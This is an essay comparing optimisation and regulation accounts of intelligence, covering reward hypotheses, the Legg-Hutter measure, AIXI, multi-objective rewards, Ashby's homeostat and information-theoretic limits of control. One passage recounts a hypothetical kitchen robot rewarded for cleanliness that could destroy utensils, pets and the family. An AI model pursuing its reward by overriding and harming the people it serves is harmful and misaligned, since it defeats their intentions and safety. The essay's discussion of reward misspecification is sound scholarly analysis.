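# Is intelligence better modelled as reducing uncertainty within bounds or as optimising an open-ended objective?

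## What is being compared, and what would make one model better?

Theories of intelligence disagree about what an intelligent system does. The optimisation account comes from economics, decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It defines intelligence as skill at maximising an objective such as utility or reward. The regulation account comes from physiology and from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control that took shape in the 1940s. It holds that an intelligent system keeps itself within tolerable bounds by predicting its world and reducing its uncertainty about it. Both accounts have a developed mathematics, and researchers have built working programs based on each. The accounts also overlap a good deal, since a creature usually has to stay alive to get what it wants.

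A thermostat shows why it is hard to choose between the two models. When set to 20 degrees, it switches the heater on if the room is colder than that and off if it is warmer. Most people would describe it as holding the room at 20. But one can also describe it as maximising −(T − 20)², where T is the temperature, because this score is highest at 20 degrees. At 18 degrees, heating moves the room towards 19 and a score of −1, while not heating lets it drift towards 17 and a score of −9, so a maximiser heats. At 22 it switches the heater off. Both descriptions give the same switch position at every temperature, so one could not choose between them from a log of temperatures and switch positions, however long. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, add a third description, in which the desired temperature works as a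 prediction and the heater reduces the error in it by changing the room's temperature.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 fits the goal "set the temperature to 20". The difficulty extends well beyond thermostats, because a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every action equally good and so fits any behaviour.

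### The quantities

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that a consistent agent prefers the option with the higher average utility. On the thermostat's numbers, a room certain to be at 19 degrees has utility −1, while a coin toss between 20 and 18 averages −2, so the agent takes the certain 19. Reward is a number received at each step, and a reinforcement learner tries to get a large total over time. Three hours at 18, 19 and 20 degrees give rewards of −4, −1 and 0, a total of −5. Starting the heater an hour earlier makes the temperatures 19, 20 and 20, which raises the total to −1.

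The regulation account needs some information theory. Suppose a model of a room gives probability 0.8 to "about right", 0.1 to "too cold" and 0.1 to "too warm". The surprisal of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability under the model. Here it is 0.32 bits for "about right" and 3.32 bits for "too cold". (Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats; a nat is about 1.44 bits.) Entropy is the average surprisal, here 0.92 bits. A room that is equally likely to be in any of the three states has an entropy of 1.58 bits, so a working thermostat lowers the entropy of the room. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, as the average extra surprisal of an observer who believes the wrong one. Someone who expects the three states equally often in the room with the thermostat has 0.66 bits of extra surprisal per observation. Someone who expects the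 thermostat's distribution in a room where the states are equally likely has 0.74 bits, so the measure is not symmetrical, but it is zero whenever the two distributions are equal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the reason for using a logarithm in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If forecasters are scored in proportion to the probability they gave the true outcome, they do better by exaggerating. A forecaster who believes that rain has a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8 on average by claiming certainty and only 0.68 by reporting honestly. Under logarithmic scoring, forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

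A regulator's set point is the value around which it holds a variable, and its viability bounds are the limits outside which the system breaks down or dies. A greenhouse kept near 20 degrees, whose plants die below 5 or above 40, has a set point of 20 and viability bounds of 5 and 40. Judged by squared distance from the set point, 19 degrees is slightly worse than 20, whereas the bounds alone give no reason to prefer 20 to 30. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes a design for artificial agents that includes internal variables with preferred ranges, a penalty for straying outside them, and a weight that balances this penalty against the agent's tasks. Engineers can therefore formulate even an explicit regulator as a system that minimises a penalty.

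### Two theses

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for common features in psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found an individual dealing with an environment it cannot fully know in advance, and some idea of success. Their summary, which they also turn into a formula, has become the standard statement of the optimisation account: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They convey the goal through reward, such as food for a dog or a number for a machine, because the agent may not understand an explanation of what its trainer wants. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning and reasoning, and make no claim about what goes on inside the agent.

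Poth and colleagues think that definitions of this kind leave out too much about the body and its surroundings. They describe intelligent behaviour as "adaptive control driven by the minimisation of uncertainty in dynamic environments with limited information". Predictions have to be accurate because mistakes waste energy. Accuracy has two parts, trueness (how close predictions are on average to the correct value) and precision (how close they are to each other). A rat new to a Y-shaped maze explores both arms on foot. Once it knows the maze, it pauses at the fork, and cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, become active as if it were already walking down an arm. This mental trial and error takes less energy than exploring on foot. Poth and colleagues apply their thesis mainly to biological intelligence, so a capable machine with nothing to keep alive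 would not refute it, but such a machine would be a serious problem for the stronger thesis that all intelligence is regulation.

Both accounts can include prediction, but they seem to disagree more deeply about where goals come from. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Good predictors converge because there is only one reality to check them against, but good steerers can aim for different outcomes, as two able generals on opposite sides of a war do. The optimisation account therefore leaves the goal open. The regulation account specifies it, at least for organisms, as staying in the states in which the organism continues to exist. This makes the regulation account more specific, so it can be wrong in more ways.

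Someone who models intelligence as optimisation can reply that survival is one goal among many. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) makes this point in similar terms, treating the maintenance of one's homeostatic state as a difficult, long-lasting goal. This works as a redescription, but it doesn't explain why living things have that goal so reliably, which the regulation account at least attempts to do.

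Some positions fall outside the two camps. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including reward maximisation and predictive ability. Chen prefers prediction but finds that it cannot by itself explain how a prediction benefits anyone, and so proposes a hybrid definition that combines the ability to predict with the ability to gain from predictions. *Polyphonic Intelligence* (2026) makes the more radical objection that reducing uncertainty and optimising performance both assume convergence on a single answer, while living intelligence may look more like coordination among several processes that never fully agree.

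### "Bounds" and "open-ended"

"Bounds" can refer to survival or to computation. Survival bounds are the viability limits above. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, give the example of a fish on dry land, which is far outside the states fish normally occupy and will die unless something quickly returns it to water. Dry land is unsurprising to a land animal, so these bounds depend on the kind of system. Computational bounds are limits on time, memory and energy for thinking. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) includes them by defining intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity". Legg and Hutter rejected clauses about resource limits in definitions of intelligence as either superfluous or wrong.

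Confusing these senses leads to bad arguments. If people settle for a good enough flat because comparing them all would take a year, that shows a computational bound. It isn't evidence that they are regulating anything, because a maximiser with a slow brain would do the same. The senses are connected in animals, though, since a brain that burns too much energy on thinking pushes the body towards its survival limits.

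"Open-ended" is harder, because it can mean at least three things:

- **No maximum.** A program that scores a point for every prime number it finds can always score another.
- **No final task.** The thermostat's objective has a maximum, zero, and yet the work never finishes, because the room cools again every night.
- **No fixed goal.** A mathematician may give up primes for knots, and then judge success by a different standard.

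The prime-finding program has no maximum and no final task, but its goal is as fixed as the thermostat's. The best-known optimisation account is also open-ended in only some senses. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that Legg and Hutter's measure covers all computable environments in which the total reward is finite, so the score has an upper limit even though the range of tasks does not.

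Goals that change are a problem for both models. *Subjective functions* (2025) suggests that the search for one ultimate objective may be misguided, and that the ability to create new objectives as needed is the mark of human-like intelligence. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) likewise starts from the problems with defining general intelligence by goals. On the regulation side, Poth and colleagues allow that a well-adapted system may have to change its own goals as conditions change, which is more than holding a set point.

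### Three claims and their tests

The claim that the brain maximises reward, or that it minimises uncertainty, may be about description (the formula fits what the brain does), mechanism (something in the brain carries out the calculation) or engineering (this is how to build an intelligent machine). Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

A description of behaviour is useful if it compresses that behaviour. Dennett illustrates this in *Real Patterns* (1991) with a picture of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture is a row of black bars with a few stray dots, then "ten black, ten white, repeat, with these exceptions" is much shorter, and for Dennett that saving makes the pattern real. As the noise grows, the list of exceptions gets longer, until the saving disappears.

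*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies the idea to goals. It compares the probability of a system's behaviour under two kinds of description, as a device that follows input-output rules and as an agent that pursues a goal, with simpler descriptions starting out more probable. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground does not explain its parabolic path. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is easier to describe as an agent, because its rules amount to a vast list of numbers, while the goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words. A thermostat's rule and goal are about equally long, so neither description is clearly better.

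*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies how well a goal predicts behaviour. In its example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on "it wants cheese" has an average log-probability of −0.50 nats, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure counts any systematic relation between behaviour and the goal.

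These methods are good at distinguishing goals from reflexes or chance, but much less good at distinguishing the optimisation account from the regulation account, because "stay between 5 and 40 degrees" is itself a goal that can be written as a utility function. Orseau and colleagues also note a limit of compression itself. If computing time is ignored, a device description can include a general-purpose planner, so it is at most a fixed amount longer than the agent description.

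New predictions are a stricter test of the two models. A heating controller that maximises the night's total score may respond to a forecast of cold by overheating the room to 21 at dusk, which scores −1, to avoid 17 at dawn, which scores −9. A simple switch turns the heating on only once the room is cold. Early heating would therefore count against the simple switch, but not against the regulation account, which includes allostasis, regulation that acts ahead of a predicted need. Behaviour well inside the bounds is a better test. An animal that is fed, safe and in familiar surroundings has little left to correct, whereas an agent whose objective has no maximum should keep pursuing it. This test still needs care, because the animal may have uncertainty left to reduce.

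When two descriptions fit equally well, the choice between them depends on which is more useful. In an essay that Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton observes that a resident is better off thinking about a thermostat's goal, and a repair technician about its parts. Chen borrows a fuller list of criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who said a definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for science and simple. Carnap held that such a definition can be more or less satisfactory, but that there is no clear answer to whether it is correct.

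Claims about mechanism do have right and wrong answers, but judging them requires evidence about a system's internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because the search was done by its designer. The thermostat is not an optimiser either. It only compares a measured temperature with a set point, so regulation is the better description of its mechanism. Claims that a system works by reducing uncertainty need the same caution, since Corcoran and colleagues warn that a system may behave as if it minimised free energy, a stand-in for surprisal, without computing it.

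Getting internal evidence is possible but laborious. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grid mazes to a goal square. They trained a small network to decode a map of the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map, which suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than weak pursuit of the goal. In another test, the model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. But the researchers could not reliably change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, so they had not shown that it uses the map to choose them.

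The test of an engineering claim is what people can build with it. In an interview with AIhub, Sutton calls a general ability to maximise reward intelligence "almost by definition", which makes reward the natural thing to train on. The regulation account is less specific about what to build. In *Interoceptive machine framework*, an agent whose internal state deteriorates may become more cautious or may explore more. Both responses have biological precedent, so only trials can settle which works better. A fair comparison of the two accounts would give reward-maximising and regulating agents the same tasks, data and computing power. The result would still leave the question of mechanism open, because optimisation can produce a regulator. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, and many of the animals it produced regulate internal states such as body temperature.

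## How does the optimisation account work, and why is it thought to be general?

### From consistent choices to utility

The claim that optimisation is general rests first on a theorem about choice. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between gambles, such as a coin toss that pays either an apple or a bar of chocolate. They proved that if the agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms, it chooses as though it were maximising average utility. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the axioms roughly as follows:

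- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It may like apples and bananas equally, but it may not lack a view.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", however the coin is weighted.
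- Continuity: if it ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, then at some probability it is indifferent between a certain banana and a gamble on the other two.

Continuity turns a ranking into numbers. If the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0, and the agent is indifferent between getting the banana for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, then the banana has a utility of 0.7. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer, so utilities of 20 for the apple, 17 for the banana and 10 for the chocolate would describe the same preferences.

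The converse also holds, so preferences that break an axiom have no such utility function. But the theorem only describes the agent's preferences. An agent that followed a long list of fixed rules could satisfy all four axioms without containing a utility function or calculating averages. The theorem also doesn't restrict what the agent wants, so it is no reason by itself to prefer the optimisation account over the regulation account.

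Psychologists, including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, also found many ways in which people's choices break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person may have a consistent goal but pursue it badly. This reply defends the axioms as an account of goals, but it makes the theorem less informative about behaviour. Completeness is debatable even for goals, because someone may have no preference between a more just outcome and a more merciful one without being indifferent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that encoding a goal as a reward rules out incomparable values of this kind.

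### What a reward can express

A reinforcement learner needs a number at each step, whereas the theorem supplies a utility for a whole history. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step. Bowling and colleagues tried to find the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

A utility function over histories is easy to turn into rewards if each reward can depend on everything that has happened. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far, and the rewards add up to the final utility, apart from a constant. Computing such a reward may take a complete memory, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent experience.

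A Markov reward exists only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, which concerns delay. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone has a good day or a bad day, and a dull train journey has to come before one of the two. If later rewards are not discounted, the axiom requires the person not to care which day the journey precedes, because the journey is equally bad either way. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the utility of a history equals the reward for its first step plus a discount factor times the utility of the rest.

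Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks that no Markov reward captures. In one, a designer wants an agent on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever of the four it is. No reward based on the agent's position and its move can make the four policies that do this better than all the others.

A smaller task of theirs, adapted here to use buttons, shows why. A robot passes through two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and must press a different colour in each. Pressing red or blue earns a or b in the first room, and c or d in the second. Both correct sequences must earn the highest possible total, M, so a + d = M and b + c = M. The wrong sequences, red-red and blue-blue, earn a + c and b + d. These add up to 2M, and since neither can exceed M, both equal M. Any reward that makes both correct sequences optimal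 therefore makes the wrong ones optimal too.

The robot lacks memory. If its observations included the last colour it pressed, a reward of 1 for changing colour would solve the problem. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom, and note that Abel and others later repaired it by adding this kind of information to the state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that reward machines, which let the reward depend on a record of earlier events, can also express this kind of task.

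Such failures are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random tasks, 200 at a time, for small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. They give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate before choosing its reward.

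Goals that include limits raise a different problem, which matters for any comparison with regulation. A taxi firm might want the highest average fare, provided that its batteries do not run down on average. A fast route earns 10 and uses 2 units of charge, while a slow route earns 4 and uses none. The fast route breaks the condition, so the firm prefers the slow one. Its preference reverses if a coin flip decides between the chosen route and a charging stop that earns nothing and adds 4 units. The fast option then averages a fare of 5 and a gain of 1 unit, and the slow option averages a fare of 2 and a gain of 2 units. Both meet the condition, so the firm prefers the fast route. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use a similar abstract case to show that goals with constraints on averages can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

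Limits on individual outcomes are easier to include, since a utility function can give a very low value to any journey that ends with a flat battery. An absolute rule against risking death would break continuity, because no probability of survival short of certainty would be high enough. Animals that cross open ground to feed do not seem to follow such a rule, so their viability bounds may fit into a utility function as heavy penalties.

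### A score over every computable task

These results concern one goal at a time and give no way to say which of two agents is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter turned their definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a score for any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the whole history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. Because the environment produces the reward, each environment is also a task. E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

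K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,048,576. Earning half the maximum reward in the simpler environment therefore adds 512 times as much to the score as earning the full reward in the more complex one.

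The environments must be weighted unequally, because infinitely many of them cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. The score rewards agents that choose the simpler hypothesis, at least on average.

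The measure also gives narrow systems low scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would earn a high reward at chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue could do almost nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. More memory raises the score further, and so does planning. In one of their examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward would not choose to climb, so it would get the larger reward only by accident.

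The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. It starts with every computable environment, weighted by simplicity, and adjusts the weights by how well each has predicted events so far. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Even this ideal optimiser devotes much of its effort to reducing uncertainty, though only as a means to reward. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute K for every environment, and even if one could, calculating the expected rewards would be infeasible. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* notes that the score is computable only in the limit, so any practical test has to approximate it.

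The cap on total reward replaces discounting, the usual way to keep an endless sum finite. An agent that discounts reward by 5% per step plans only about 20 steps ahead, and whatever horizon one picks, some task needs a longer one. With a cap, Legg and Hutter did not have to pick. The cost is that rewards have to shrink or stop. A program that looks for primes could earn half a point for the first, a quarter for the second and so on, always with more to gain but never reaching 1. The weights of all the environments also add up to no more than 1, so the intelligence score has the same ceiling, and only the range of tasks is open-ended. (Whether a capped goal restrains an agent's behaviour is a separate matter.)

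The weights are the most vulnerable part of the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to success in decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the mathematics. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language alters program lengths by at most a fixed amount. Legg and Hutter expect this amount to be small for reasonable languages, but even 20 bits would change a weight by a factor of about a million. The measure also assumes that the agent wants the reward. A brilliant player who always loses on purpose would score low, which is odd if the aim was to measure ability.

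### One reward, many abilities

Legg and Hutter's formula scores any agent's intelligence, but it doesn't explain why an agent would have memory or language. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities exist because they help an agent maximise reward in its environment.

They argue by example. In one example, which *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) quotes and disputes, a kitchen robot is rewarded only for cleanliness. It needs perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, and memory to recall where they are. If it can follow a conversation, it can predict the next mess, and with some social skill it can encourage the children to make less of it. None of these abilities needs a reward of its own. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes another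 example, in which an agent earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a company.

This argument depends mostly on the richness of the environment. In a kitchen with one plate and no people, the same reward would require very little intelligence. The argument also assumes that an agent that maximises reward will acquire these abilities because they would increase the reward, which holds only if the agent can learn them in a realistic time.

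Glukhov objects that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. This is a serious objection to cleanliness as an instruction, but a weaker one to the hypothesis, because overcoming the family's resistance would also take perception, planning and social skill. The objection does show that a reward sufficient for intelligence may not be sufficient for the behaviour the designer wanted.

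In an AIhub interview, *What is AI?* (2021), the interviewer complains to Sutton that the paper contains little about internal models. Sutton answers that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it. An agent needs a model to get reward, so pursuing reward leads it to build one. He cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which is rewarded for winning and still develops subtle concepts such as king safety. A chess program receives no reward until the game ends. Until then, it uses its value function, a learned prediction of the final reward, to estimate whether it is winning. In the previous section's terms, Sutton's claim is much more about description and engineering than about mechanism.

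In the same interview, Sutton says that homeostasis and reward maximisation are in one sense opposites, because a homeostatic system is told what to do and drives its errors to zero, while a maximiser has to work out what to do. This is true of a thermostat, but less so of an animal that has to learn where to find water before it is thirsty. Sutton also thinks that people value understanding the world separately from food and drink, and he describes predicting and controlling one's stream of data as a never-ending activity. This is similar to the regulation account, except that for Sutton understanding is probably one source of reward rather than the source of every goal.

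By 2025 the case had become more of a forecast. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that new agents will reach superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience, whereas language models learned mostly from human data. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) summarises the proposal as agents that live in a continuing stream of experience and improve throughout their lifetimes, on the grounds that a system trained only to reproduce human knowledge cannot reliably get beyond it. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects this with Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that the largest advances in AI have come from methods that use a lot of computation and little built-in human knowledge. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver had left DeepMind by March 2026 to found the company Ineffable Intelligence,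 with reported seed funding of around a billion dollars.

An agent could learn from experience without any reward, though, by exploring the world and improving its predictions. If agents that learn from experience outperform those that learn from human text, this will count against relying on human data, but it will support the reward hypothesis only if reward caused the difference.

### One number or several?

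Vamplew and colleagues agree that intelligent agents maximise reward but deny that the reward can be a single number. An animal has to eat, drink and avoid pain, and a self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy and the risk of harm. Silver and colleagues had said that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew's group replies that weighted sums miss some of the best compromises.

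Suppose an animal can spend the day at a place with 10 units of food and no water, one with 10 units of water and no food, or one with 4 units of each. If food has weight w and water 1 − w, the places score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the third place score highest, although it is the only one where the animal can both eat and drink.

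A good reply is that a single number need not be a weighted sum. If the score is food multiplied by water, the third place gets 16 and the others get 0. The value of a drink then depends on how much the animal has eaten, so the reward is not Markov if the animal observes only its surroundings, but it is Markov if the animal also senses its hunger and thirst. The brain assigns food a higher value when an animal is hungry. Vamplew and colleagues treat this as evidence against a single objective, but a single objective that depends on the state of the body would have the same effect.

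This reply does not cover lexicographic orderings, in which the smallest gain on the first goal outweighs any gain on the second, because no single number can represent such preferences. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that, apart from degenerate cases, for any given set of deterministic policies there is a multidimensional Markov reward that picks it out. A single number cannot always do this, as the two-button task shows. Bowling and colleagues accept that several numbers express more, but point out that the extra goals violate at least one of their axioms. The disagreement is then about whether a reasonable goal has to satisfy the axioms, and for lexicographic goals the axiom in question is continuity.

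In the AIhub interview, Sutton replies that people who think they have many goals are really choosing between strategies for one goal. They want a fancy car and a nice home, find that they cannot afford both, and trade them off. This shows that people reach decisions, which they could also do by tossing a coin. Their decisions would support a single utility function only if they were consistent with one another.

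Vamplew and colleagues also have a practical argument, which seems to me the stronger one.

A delivery robot that records only "speed minus energy used" cannot tell how much each part contributed to the score. If the price of electricity doubles, it has to learn again. A robot that tracks speed and energy separately can recalculate at once, and can also explain its decisions in terms of the trade-off it made. To choose a route, it still needs a rule for combining the two scores. Vamplew and colleagues call this rule its utility, so their dispute with Silver and his co-authors takes place within the optimisation account.

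### Explaining any behaviour after the fact

Glukhov's most damaging objection is that the hypothesis can fit any behaviour if its defenders are free to enlarge the reward. Glukhov argues that the typical innovator can expect a negligible or even slightly negative reward, since society captures most of the gains. A defender can add a sense of calling or personal fulfilment until the total is positive, but then it is unclear what innovators are maximising, or how they could know they are maximising it. Glukhov sees the same weakness in *Homo economicus*, the model of people as rational maximisers of wealth, and compares the hypothesis with behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by histories of reward and punishment. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) similarly calls the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and objects that the only specific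 evidence offered for it is its consistency with solutions already observed.

The objection succeeds against any reward inferred from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, but it is much weaker when the reward is chosen first. AlphaZero's designers chose winning as the reward before training began. The program could have failed to develop any notion of king safety, so its success was informative.

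The axioms also give the hypothesis some content by ruling out certain patterns of choice. An agent that reverses its preferences as the taxi firm does is not maximising the average utility of fares and battery charge. A defender of the hypothesis could still redescribe the outcomes, perhaps by counting the firm's relief at meeting its condition as part of the payoff, but then Glukhov's objection applies again.

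Nobody has written down what animals find rewarding, so a fair test would be to estimate an animal's reward from one set of choices and use it to predict another. For example, the reward estimated from a rat's choices between food and water when both are easy to get should predict its choices when water takes more work, with no new terms in the formula. Glukhov is right about that rat if the formula needs a new term for every new choice, because it is then no shorter than a list of the choices.

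## How does reducing uncertainty keep a system within bounds?

### A machine that rewires itself

In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed the homeostat, a machine that could bring its own variables back into range after a fault. He built it from four Royal Air Force bomb control units and put a pivoting magnet on top of each. Each magnet's position affected the currents that moved the others. The connections between the units didn't change while all four magnets stayed near the centre. If a magnet swung too far, a switch changed one of the connections at random every two or three seconds until the magnets settled.

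In one test Ashby reversed a connection by hand, so that small movements grew instead of dying away. Three new settings failed, and the fourth brought the magnets back to the centre. In another test he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre. The machine became unstable and then reached settings that worked. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

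Ashby compared this with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, an ordinary automatic pilot makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would change its connections until the plane flew level, if there was time. Di Paolo (2006) distinguishes disturbances that a regulator can correct as it is from those that force it to reorganise, and suggests that a system that recovers from the second kind has learned something.

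The homeostat's random search is a very basic kind of learning. Each new setting is no more likely to work than the last, and the search stops at the first one that works. A setting either works or fails, so the homeostat cannot improve gradually. It also has no lasting memory, so if it adapts to one situation and then to another, it usually has to start from scratch when it meets the first again. It cannot avoid a sudden disaster that gives no warning. Random search also takes far too long in large systems. If each unit had an independent one-in-two chance of settling on each trial, four units would all settle together on one trial in 16, but 40 units would do so on only about one in a trillion. At three seconds a trial, that would take about 100,000 years on average.

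The homeostat fits half of the regulation account. It keeps any setting that holds the magnets in range, without searching for the best one. But it makes no predictions, which shows that simple regulation can work without them.

### Having enough responses

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) set out the law of requisite variety, which relates the variety of a regulator's responses to the variety of the disturbances it faces. "Variety" means the number of different states something can take, or the logarithm of that number. The law applies to any regulator, whether it works by luck or by foresight.

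Suppose eight equally likely kinds of weather would warm a greenhouse by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 degrees. The gardener can open a vent, which cools the greenhouse by 4 degrees, or leave it shut. The weather has an entropy of 3 bits and the vent's position has at most 1. If the gardener opens the vent only when the weather would add 4 degrees or more, the greenhouse ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees warmer. These four outcomes are equally likely, so 2 bits of uncertainty remain.

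No other rule for the vent leaves fewer outcomes. At least one of its two positions has to serve four or more kinds of weather, and for a fixed vent position each kind of weather produces a different temperature. At least four temperatures therefore occur. The general version, with D for the disturbance, R for the response and Z for the outcome, is:

H(Z) ≥ H(Z given R) = H(D given R) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

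The first step holds because knowing the response cannot, on average, increase the uncertainty about the outcome. The equality holds because, once the response is known, the outcome and the disturbance determine each other. The last step holds because learning the response removes at most H(R) of the uncertainty about the disturbance. In the greenhouse, this gives a lower bound of 3 − 1 = 2 bits on the uncertainty about the outcome.

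The equality assumes that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. This isn't true of a deep cellar, which stays at the same temperature in all eight kinds of weather without anyone doing anything. Fur and shells give animals some of the same protection, so the law applies only to the disturbances that get past them.

The law also shows that a regulator can be much simpler if it only has to keep a system within a range rather than at an exact value. If the plants can stand 3 degrees of warming, a vent with two positions is enough, whereas the gardener would need eight responses to hold the greenhouse at exactly one temperature. This alone doesn't favour the regulation account, because a maximiser might also use only two positions if each extra one lowered its score.

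The law concerns only the number of possible outcomes, not their value. Staying within a small set of states limits a system's entropy, but a system can have low entropy and still be outside its bounds. For example, if a greenhouse stays at a constant 50°C, its temperature has zero entropy, but the plants die. Reducing uncertainty is therefore part of regulation, but the regulator also needs a target.

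### What sensing is worth

The gardener has to know something about the weather to open the vent at the right times. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much such knowledge can achieve. They compared a controller that senses the system with one that acts blindly, and found this limit:

entropy removed with sensing ≤ most entropy removable without sensing + I

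Here I is the mutual information between the system and the controller, the amount by which knowing the controller's state reduces uncertainty about the system's state. For each bit of information it gathers, the controller can remove at most one extra bit of entropy from the system.

In their example, a coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the controller can either leave it alone or turn it over. If the controller does not look, the coin still has 1 bit of entropy whatever the controller does. If it looks, it gains 1 bit of information and can remove all the uncertainty by turning the coin over only when it shows tails. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the controller gains 0.53 bits, and the coin's entropy falls by the same amount, to 0.47 bits. The controller would not need to look if it could place the coin heads up, because that action gives the same result from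 either starting position.

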